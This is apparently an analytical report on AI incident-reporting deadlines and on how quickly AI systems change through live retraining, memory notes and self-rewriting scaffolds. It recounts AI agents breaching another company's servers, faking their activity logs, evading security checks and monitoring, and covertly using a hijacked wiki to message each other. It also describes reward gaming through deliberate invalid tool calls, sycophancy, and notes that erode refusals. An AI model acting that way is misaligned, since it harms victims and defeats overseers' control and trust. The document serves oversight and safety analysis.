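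Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation, which found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the investigation also found the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. The state had already given its view on the threshold by then, and its conclusion may still be right because the findings don't resolve the question of catastrophic risk.

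This case shows a weakness in starting the clock at discovery. The law made the duty to report depend partly on whether the agents had hidden their actions, and investigators needed weeks to find that out. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce this kind of information, so the law shouldn't require a developer to have it before reporting. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so their 72-hour windows would have raised the same problem had they been in force.

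### The five-day European deadline

If the Code applied, it would have been more demanding. OpenAI has signed the Code, which has a five-day reporting window for serious cybersecurity breaches, even if they cause no death or injury. The agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, which would be hard to call minor.

If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the report was due by 25 July. Its public announcement came on 21 July, but this was not a report to the AI Office. For example, it didn't give the start and end dates of the intrusion, which the Code requires in the first report.

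The clock could conceivably have started earlier. By 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were moving through the company's network and had set off a security alert. If that was already a serious cybersecurity breach, the report was due by 2 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI could argue that the agents had so far affected only its own systems and that the episode was at most a near miss, which does not start the clock. The Code doesn't define how serious a breach must be.

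A more basic dispute is whether EU law covers this kind of testing. The Next Web notes that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies once a developer has placed a model on the market. OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was never released. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. This argument doesn't settle whether the duty applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

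However, the Code commits developers to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which would include development. The Act's exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI didn't plan to test its agents in the real world, but they ended up there. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by the regulatory news service MLex (2026), argues that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

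Uuk's argument fits the purpose of the reporting duty, since Hugging Face suffered the same damage whether or not OpenAI had released the model. But a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the law behind it, and the wording about placing a model on the market favours OpenAI. Until the Commission or a court decides, a developer can't be sure that any European reporting deadline applies during its internal tests.

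### Events that came to light in September

The Hugging Face case became public within two weeks because the victim was a technology company with its own security team. Another case involving OpenAI's agents took months. The agents took over an unused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Mission Local dates the incident to May, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, more than three months later.

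Outside researchers discovered the takeover after OpenAI's monitoring had missed it. Reuters found that the company's leaders then knew about it for weeks before they said anything publicly. The delay therefore included both the time before anyone noticed the takeover and the weeks before the public confirmation, but only those weeks could fall within a reporting window.

OpenAI has since filed a report about the wiki with the European Commission. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the standard of "without undue delay". Which deadline applied is also unclear. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. The Next Web argues that a model which behaves in unintended ways without a concrete consequence "has no obvious reporting clock". OpenAI had five days from the time it knew of its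 model's involvement if the takeover counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, but may have had no deadline otherwise.

Checking whether a company met such a deadline requires evidence of what its staff knew and when. That evidence is thin even for the Hugging Face case. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The account of what OpenAI's staff saw in late May therefore comes from the company itself.

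In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were still examining tens of thousands of episodes from recent months, according to unnamed sources cited in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). The episodes, many of which had not become public, included agents escaping from test environments, taking over websites and trying to get around monitoring.

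That number is too high as a count of the reports authorities may have missed, because it includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies. But in episodes that became public that month, OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Under the Code, the clock for any reportable event in that backlog would start only when the company learned that its model was involved.

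## How quickly can further training change a released model?

Cursor, a company that makes AI software for programmers, can train its coding model on customers' reactions and release the new version about five hours later. OpenAI released major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, about ten weeks apart. More frequent updates aren't necessarily larger. Cursor's have had modest measured effects, while some short experiments have nearly tripled a model's score and others have lowered it.

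### The training cycle

Developers often apply reinforcement learning to a model that is already in use. A program rewards some of the model's outputs, then adjusts the weights to make similar outputs more likely. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI and chip industries, describes the ordinary version, in which the model practises in a simulated environment. For a coding model, the environment runs the code and scores it by the share of tests it passes.

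Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how Cursor learns from its customers instead. A simulation can copy a programmer's computer fairly well, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer. Composer is Cursor's agent for larger programming tasks, and each training cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, from customers' work with the current checkpoint.
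2. Software converts the customers' reactions into rewards, which are numbers that rate what the model did.
3. A training program calculates how to adjust the weights and produces a new checkpoint.
4. Automated tests check that the new checkpoint isn't significantly worse than the old one.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint, and customers' reactions to it become the data for the next cycle.

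What the model learns depends on how the developer sets the rewards. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example from Tab, a Cursor model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The training program gives 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, deducts 0.25 for a rejected one, and gives nothing if Tab makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

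0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The result is positive only if p is above 25%, so training teaches Tab to make no suggestion when the chance is lower. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50%. Cursor could therefore make Tab offer suggestions much less often by changing two numbers, although the real reward also depends on factors such as the size of the suggestion.

### Where the time goes

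In 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, or over 30 million every two hours. Composer's five hours cover the whole cycle, including the wait for customers, who usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit.

Cursor has a technical reason to release new versions quickly. The calculation that adjusts the weights works properly only with data from the version it is adjusting. After an update, the reactions Cursor has already collected are to the previous version, so it has to release the new one to get suitable data. A company that trains this way can't hold a checkpoint back for two weeks of tests unless it pauses training or uses old data. Jackson and colleagues warn that old data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the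 point where it helps.

Better engineering could shorten the computing part of the cycle. In ordinary reinforcement learning, chips sit idle while the longest attempts finish. *RollPacker*, a system that reorders this work, trains models 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as a widely used open-source program. But faster computing can't make customers respond sooner. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, because customers may check the work only every few hours. More capable agents could therefore have slower training cycles.

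### Which tests a fast cycle leaves out

Five hours leaves little time for tests that need people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's checks for ChatGPT updates. OpenAI runs automated tests of ability, personality and safety, and experienced staff spend a lot of time talking to the model. It then runs an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. For the most advanced models, OpenAI also tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and asks people inside and outside the company to try to provoke harmful behaviour.

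Jackson and colleagues describe only automated tests between training and deploying a Composer checkpoint. They have used A/B tests to measure improvements, but they don't say that each checkpoint must pass one before release. A developer could require this, and RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source version of Cursor's method, puts an A/B test before deployment. But a test that lasts a few hours can't detect a harm that takes weeks to appear, such as a security hole in code that nobody has attacked yet.

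Training on live data can also create new faults. Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer received no penalty for them. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on purpose in tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

Composer also began to ask customers clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't punish it for code it hadn't written. This fault was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Without a correction, the training would have made edits much rarer. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

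### Which products learn this way

Cursor's schedule is unusual, but OpenAI also made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year without renaming it. Each update combined many small changes to the training process that staff had tested separately. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain therefore overstated the contrast with Cursor when they wrote that most other developers gave users a new model only as part of a named release every few months.

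The evidence for other products is weaker. Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026), an article on a technology site, reports that the chatbot updates its capabilities weekly based on real-world use. The report is second-hand, and the updates could change the model's weights or only the software around it. ZenML's *LLMOps database* has a clearer example from Shopify, which provides software for online shops. Shopify trains a model on experience from live use to improve it at writing data requests. The system matches or exceeds the quality of the leading general models and costs 96% less.

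Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* explains why few companies do this. Before letting a released model change routinely, a company needs to protect customers' privacy, stop outsiders from poisoning the training data, test each version and be able to undo a bad update. The commentary predicts that such training will start in valuable, heavily used products with clear feedback, a description that fits Cursor.

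The method may spread to larger models. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, still often called xAI, has acquired Cursor and trained its Grok 4.5 model alongside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A company that develops frontier models now owns the best-documented system for training a model on live use, though this doesn't mean that Grok will change every five hours.

### Named releases and unannounced updates

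A developer can present a model as new, usually with an announcement and test results (a named release), or replace the checkpoint behind a name people already use (an unannounced update). Cursor releases its frequent Composer checkpoints through "Auto", a setting in which the software chooses the model, so a customer may never learn that the model has changed.

A model's name is a poor guide to how much it has changed. Cursor gave Composer 2.5 a new name, though it built the model on the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name R1 for its May 2025 update and added only a date code, 0528. The updated model scored 87.5% on AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, according to *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025). The original R1, released four months earlier, had scored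 70%. An official reading an incident report that identified the model only as "R1" would not know which version was involved.

Named releases have also become very frequent. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Those releases were at most about 16 days apart on average. A large developer can work on several models at once, so this gap is not the time it takes to train one.

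In June 2026, Musk announced an even more ambitious plan to release a model trained entirely from scratch every month for the rest of the year, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社's *马斯克：今年每月都发布一个全新大模型* (2026). That schedule appears to have been hard to keep. Grok 4.5 came out in July, but on 10 November Musk said that Grok 4.8 had only just entered reinforcement learning. He blamed the longer development partly on an engineering rewrite, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

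### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged some users' anger, doubts and impulsive plans, which OpenAI said could raise safety concerns. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI hadn't actively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

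The update combined several changes that had each looked useful on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests before release looked fine, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it relied on the favourable results when it released the model. An A/B test is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people often like an answer that agrees with them.

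After everyone had the update, OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday, OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday 29 April, and Altman expected paying users to have it later that day, according to the technology news site The Decoder (2025).

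Counting from the start of the release, OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognise the fault and about five to remove it. That was quick, but the fault was easy to see because it affected the tone of ordinary conversations and hundreds of millions of people were using the product.

On Composer's schedule, a developer could release 14 more checkpoints in the three days before it recognised such a fault. Later checkpoints would probably inherit the fault, so the developer would have to identify the last good version before it could roll back. The fault could also grow if users gave flattering answers better ratings, because each cycle would then reward more flattery.

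OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first. Each extra check takes time, so it is easier to fit into a ten-week cycle than a five-hour one.

### How much a short training run can change

Cursor's published measurements show modest changes. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in customers' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many checkpoints this took, so the changes can't be attributed to a single five-hour cycle.

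Tab's figures look larger. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old version made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new version would make 790 and users would accept about 303. Users therefore got almost the same number of useful suggestions with fewer interruptions. In the terms used earlier, the training changed Tab's propensity to make suggestions much more than its capability.

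Longer training can change capability a great deal. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn its V3 model into a reasoning model called R1-Zero, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the training took about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 chips. A finished product probably has less room to improve, because its developer has already done much of this training. R1-Zero also mixed languages and was hard to read, and when DeepSeek trained the model to keep to one language, its test scores fell somewhat.

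Very little data can be enough to change a model. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports significant gains in mathematics from training on a single problem. One problem contains almost no new knowledge, so the training must mostly have brought out an ability that the model already had. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tried the same approach with 300 training steps on several kinds of task, and it worked only where the model was already strong. Short training therefore seems better at bringing out hidden abilities than at creating new ones. Tests before release can still miss an ability that the model doesn't yet show.

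Researchers are also trying to make continual training practical for more products. Developers usually can't see the environment in which a customer uses the model, and real use produces written feedback instead of scores. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes extracting lessons from this feedback, training them into the weights, redeploying the model and repeating the process. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, discusses research by Jiajun Fan and colleagues on a model that adjusts its own weights. The researchers tested the model by giving it a damaged version of itself to repair, which is an easier goal to define than learning something new.

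Two experiments from 2026 come closer to a product that learns while people use it. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to follow its instructions while another model tried to talk it out of them. They updated the model's weights while it kept running. After 100 scenarios, its success rate rose from 27.2% to 75.2% with the best training method, SDPO, which trains a model to answer as it would if it had already seen feedback on its attempt. The 75.2% includes scenarios used in training. On scenarios it hadn't yet seen, the model averaged 61.2%. A busy product could collect 100 conversations within minutes.

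The model also forgot some of what it had learned. Depending on the training method, its success rate on earlier scenarios ended 4.2 to 8.3 percentage points below its best result. All the scenarios were of the same general kind, so the experiment can't show whether the model got worse at unrelated work. With another training method, performance became unstable when the researchers reused old data for too many updates.

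*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller and less reliable gains. The model, also a small one, worked through 109 tasks in four environments. The researchers scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so the results measure what it had learned from earlier tasks. They compared SDPO with GRPO, which rewards an attempt for doing better than the average of several attempts at the same task.

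| Environment | No training | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a software library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 44.8% |
| Measuring things in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| Correcting database queries | 28.5% | 33.1% | 27.8% |
| **Average** | **28.8%** | **37.0%** | **27.1%** |

SDPO, which had nearly tripled the success rate in the experiment by Fallah and colleagues, lowered the average here and lowered the file management score by 13 percentage points. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that works well on one task will help on another. On the database tasks, SDPO barely changed the success rate, but the model more often submitted an answer without first running a query to check it, a change that a developer looking only at the success rate would miss.

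In both experiments, the researchers trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model, so removing the adapter would undo the training. Mirtaheri and colleagues got a larger improvement without any training by letting the model reread its own earlier attempts, which raised its average success rate to 49.4%.

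## How quickly can memory, tools and scaffolds change a system whose weights stay fixed?

An AI system can change within minutes while its weights stay the same. A new instruction can apply from the next conversation, and a stored note takes effect the next time the system reads it. In experiments, changes that left the weights fixed raised success rates from 10% to 99% on an arithmetic puzzle and from 5% to 40% on programming tasks, though systems that already work well usually gain much less. Such changes can also make a system less safe, even when nobody intended them.

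### How a system learns from its notes

A language model normally starts each conversation without any record of earlier ones, so it can make the same mistake every day. Memory gives it a record in the form of text. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, describe a simple version with three steps:

1. The model reads a new problem together with its notes and writes an answer.
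2. The same model, under different instructions, judges whether the answer seems correct and whether anything in it could help with later problems.
3. It adds, corrects or deletes notes, then moves on to the next problem.

If M₁ stands for the notes before a problem and M₂ for the notes after it, the loop is:

answer = solve(problem, M₁)

M₂ = edit(M₁, problem, answer)

This loop doesn't change the weights, but each answer depends on the notes the model has saved, so the system can behave very differently on its hundredth problem than on its first. The model isn't told whether its answers are right, so it can also save wrong ones.

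Notes soon become too long to read in full, so in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) the agent reads only the relevant ones. Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson. Software compares the new task with earlier ones and gives the agent the notes from the most similar tasks. After the task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes new notes about failures as well as successes. For example, if the agent missed an old order because it read only the first page of results, the model might write a note about looking for further pages.

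### What notes add

Suzgun and colleagues tried their loop on the Game of 24, in which a player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles without notes and 99% with them, because early in the test with notes it wrote and saved a short program that tries every combination, then reused it. With empty notes and similar instructions it solved 19%, so the notes account for about 80 of the 89 percentage points gained.

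Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12% to 14%. One useful note accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two models, and it would have been hard to predict which model would write it. Small models such as GPT-4o-mini gained little because they produced too few correct answers worth saving.

The gains are smaller on more varied work. ReasoningBank raised three models' success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites such as online shops and forums, and the agents needed fewer steps. An older method, which saved whole routines that had worked, slightly lowered one model's score.

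In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep the notes as a long list of separate entries, each with a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. Their method, ACE, changes single entries instead of rewriting the whole list. They tested it on AppWorld, where an agent works with simulated email, files and other apps. DeepSeek-V3.1's average score rose from 42.4% to 59.5%, although nobody gave it the correct answers. Without a warm-up on practice tasks, the score rose only to 56.1%.

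| Method | Model | Test | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | GPT-4o | Game of 24, 100 puzzles | 10% | 99% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Game of 24, 100 puzzles | 12% | 14% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2024, 30 mathematics questions | 23% | 50% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena, over 680 tasks | 40.5% | 48.8% |
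| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena, over 680 tasks | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| ReasoningBank | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena, over 680 tasks | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | 42.4% | 59.5% |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Labelling figures in financial documents | 70.7% | 67.3% |

The last row shows a loss. In the simulated apps, the agent's code either ran or failed, which showed whether a step had worked. In this version of the financial test, the agent got no such signal and filled its notes with misleading lessons.

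A system can also lose useful information when it condenses its notes. When Zhang and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, the model at one point replaced 18,282 tokens of notes with a 122-token summary. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1% in that single step, below the 63.7% the model scored with no notes.

Building notes is quick and cheap. ACE took about 2.6 hours to learn from its practice tasks in AppWorld, and a run on the financial test took 1.5 hours and cost $2.90 in model fees. Anyone who can pay to use a model over the internet can give it notes, while Cursor's training cycle takes about five hours and can only be run by a company that controls the model's weights.

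*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that its method trains 13.6 times as fast as ACE, with about a fifth as many practice attempts. If that speedup held on AppWorld, where ACE took 2.6 hours, training would take about 12 minutes.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) studies a setting closer to ordinary office use. Its agent learned from verdicts on its work and from later corrections. With Mistral Large as the model, the agent succeeded 2.6 times as often on a single attempt as an agent that could only search a fixed set of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed.

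The notes remained useful when the researchers gave them to a different model. A company can therefore replace the model and keep what its agent has learned. But rolling back a faulty model does not remove the bad notes it wrote.

### A change without a release

An assistant's notes build up separately for each user or organisation, without the developer releasing a new version. Suppose two travel agencies buy the same booking assistant on the same day. One makes 400 bookings a week with it and the other makes four. After four weeks, one assistant has notes from 1,600 bookings and the other from 16. The developer's records show the same product and version for both.

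An investigator who wants to reproduce a mistake by the busier assistant would need a copy of its notes from the time of the mistake. The version number would not help, and the assistant may have edited the notes since.

Memory of this kind has reached commercial products. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an experimental feature for keeping notes from one context window (the text a model can consider at once) to the next. The agent can also search its earlier windows, so a long project no longer depends on a single summary that keeps shrinking.

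### What a scaffold adds

A scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", can improve a model's results. Its instructions can tell the model to check its work, and its tools can do things the model does badly alone, such as exact arithmetic. It can give the model more time to test and correct an answer. It can also run several agents, so that one writes a program while another looks for mistakes. *Meta-Harness* (2026) cites a sixfold difference in performance on the same test from changing the harness around a fixed model.

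*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) shows how such a difference can arise. With a simple scaffold of 142 lines of code, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 5% of test tasks that involved fixing faults in real software. Allowing three attempts at each task more than doubled the cost and didn't help, because each attempt ran out of context in the same way.

An automated process then improved the scaffold piece by piece, keeping only the changes that passed its checks. One new piece prevented the agent from finishing until it had made a change, the changed files had compiled and a test had run without errors. With the final scaffold, the agent solved 40% of the tasks, which came from two software projects and were not used to improve the scaffold. A process that could rewrite the whole scaffold freely produced an agent that used about 452,000 tokens per task, nearly four times as many as the original.

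The gain was large partly because the original scaffold was poor, so a company that already sells a good coding agent can't expect to multiply its success rate by eight.

Extra working time brings a smaller gain. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), the same model worked in two scaffolds, one of which kept it working for about 50 steps per task and the other for 85 to 93. In the longer-running scaffold, it solved 80.9% of one set of tasks, up from 75.2%, and 69.2% of another, up from 67.3%, at 2.6 times the cost. The work the agent did after its first successful test run repaired 24 faulty solutions and broke three good ones.

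Stronger models seem to depend less on their scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds each on 642 programming tasks. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three.

But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved over 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so their scores could not differ much between scaffolds. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 depending on the scaffold, a gap of about eight percentage points, and Inkling solved between 21 and 32. With so few tasks, some of this variation is chance. Still, a change of scaffold may matter most on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and an average score over many easy tasks would hide that effect.

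### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a different team from the one behind ACE, built a coding agent that edits its own software. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead:

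1. The program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a short programming test, and a longer one if it does well.
5. If it works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, but the agents gave themselves better editing tools, for example, and began making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

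The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, cost a significant amount in model fees and produced a new agent about every four hours. Many of these agents were worse than the ones they were derived from. When the researchers used the same agent to make every change, progress soon levelled off.

The two weeks cover only the search for a better scaffold. The result is ordinary code that anyone with a copy can install at once. It also works with other models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the final one. A company that already had the code could have made that 40-point improvement on the day it got the model.

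Later systems have loosened some of the limits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for picking agents and keeping the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the procedure that generates improvements editable too, so an agent can change how it produces later versions of itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task. A developer can't test the modified agent in advance, because it doesn't exist until the task has begun.

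### Measuring the gains in training compute

These experiments use different tests, so their percentages are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common measure called the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement.

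Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, and somebody later gives it a tool with a compute-equivalent gain of five. On tasks where the tool helps, the model now performs like one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the American threshold for a frontier model. Its compute for legal purposes is still 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. Most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Adding them was cheap, and where an improvement needed further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original. The team estimated these figures from published results and ran no experiments of its own, and each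 figure applies only to the tasks it was estimated for.

The later experiments mostly give success rates, so they can't be used to check the factor of five. They support another of the team's conclusions, that many different people can make such improvements. They also suggest that the size of a gain depends heavily on the starting point, as shown by comparing Gemini 3.8 Flash in a poor scaffold with GLM-5.3 in three good ones.

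### Do the gains carry over to real use?

A test can overstate how much a memory system helps if its tasks are nearly identical. In the Game of 24, one saved program solved almost every puzzle, but few jobs are so repetitive. *EvoDisco* (2026) uses a stricter method. The agent works through a set of practice tasks once and takes notes. The researchers then freeze the notes and test the agent on tasks it hasn't seen, so it can only benefit from lessons that apply more widely. Even so, the new tasks come from the same benchmark as the practice tasks.

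The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also reports how agents developed on one benchmark performed on the other. Improvements carried over well from SWE-bench to Polyglot, where the agent solved 28.9% of tasks, about double the original agent's score. They carried over weakly from Polyglot to SWE-bench, where the agent solved 24.5%, only 4.5 points more than the original. Both benchmarks consist of programming tasks, and the researchers never used the agents in real software development.

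Lack of feedback is another obstacle. A programming agent can run its code to test whether it works, but an agent that drafts letters or gives advice may never receive any sign that it was wrong. ACE's loss on the financial test suggests that keeping notes could make such an agent perform worse.

There is little evidence from products. OpenAI updated Codex's scaffold in September 2026 together with a new model, and reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the two changes together made the agent 1.9 times as fast at using websites as before. The figure comes from a benchmark and doesn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

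*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the effects of the scaffold from those of the model by running one fixed model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent. Each release attempted 50 tasks twice, for 3,500 runs in all. Someone who used that model through every release would have had 35 different systems with the same weights, and might well have blamed the model if one release worked worse than the last.

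Gains in real use are therefore likely, but they will probably be smaller than the most striking gains in tests. There is better real-world evidence for harmful changes, because at least one happened in public.

### Notes that make an agent less safe

An agent's notes on its past work can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent do three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarise what had worked. They then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without its notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with notes, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

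None of the notes came from harmful work. A plausible explanation is that advice on completing programming tasks makes a model more inclined to complete the next one, whatever it is.

Agents can also learn bad shortcuts from good ratings. A service agent that customers rated highly after refunds may start offering refunds nobody asked for. In one of the team's medical cases, an agent with a record of successfully reassuring users told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models took such shortcuts more than 60% of the time. The researchers wrote the past experiences by hand, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often agents do this in practice.

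Agents that wrote and reused tools introduced possible security weaknesses in more than 76% of cases. When the agents looked for tools on the internet, they failed to reject malicious ones about 93% of the time.

An agent's safety can begin to decline early. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents after every 20 steps of learning from harmless tasks in simulated homes and on websites. Attempts to make the agents misbehave soon succeeded more often. The success rate then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

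Memory may be only part of the reason agents become less safe over time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) points out that unsafe behaviour can rise over a long series of tasks even in agents without memory, because the later tasks are riskier. A fair test must therefore compare agents with and without notes on the same tasks. The paper also explains how harmless notes could make an agent unsafe. An agent that helps programmers for weeks may handle so many settings and passwords that it comes to treat them as routine, and then include a password in its answer to an innocent question. Deleting one note would not fix the agent, because no single note is wrong.

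*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that agents with fixed weights can become less reliable as their notes drift, while their replies still look well written, which makes the problem hard to notice from outside. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work for long periods, describes one way this can affect safety. Software that shortens a long record keeps what seems relevant to the task, so it may drop a rule such as "never delete customer files" if the rule doesn't come up for days, before the agent needs it.

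The same survey warns that the decline may not be gradual. In a test where agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it broke down and rarely recovered. A developer that tested such an agent only a few times could easily miss the breakdowns.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A team of agents can change even faster than one agent's notes, because each agent can copy what another just did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

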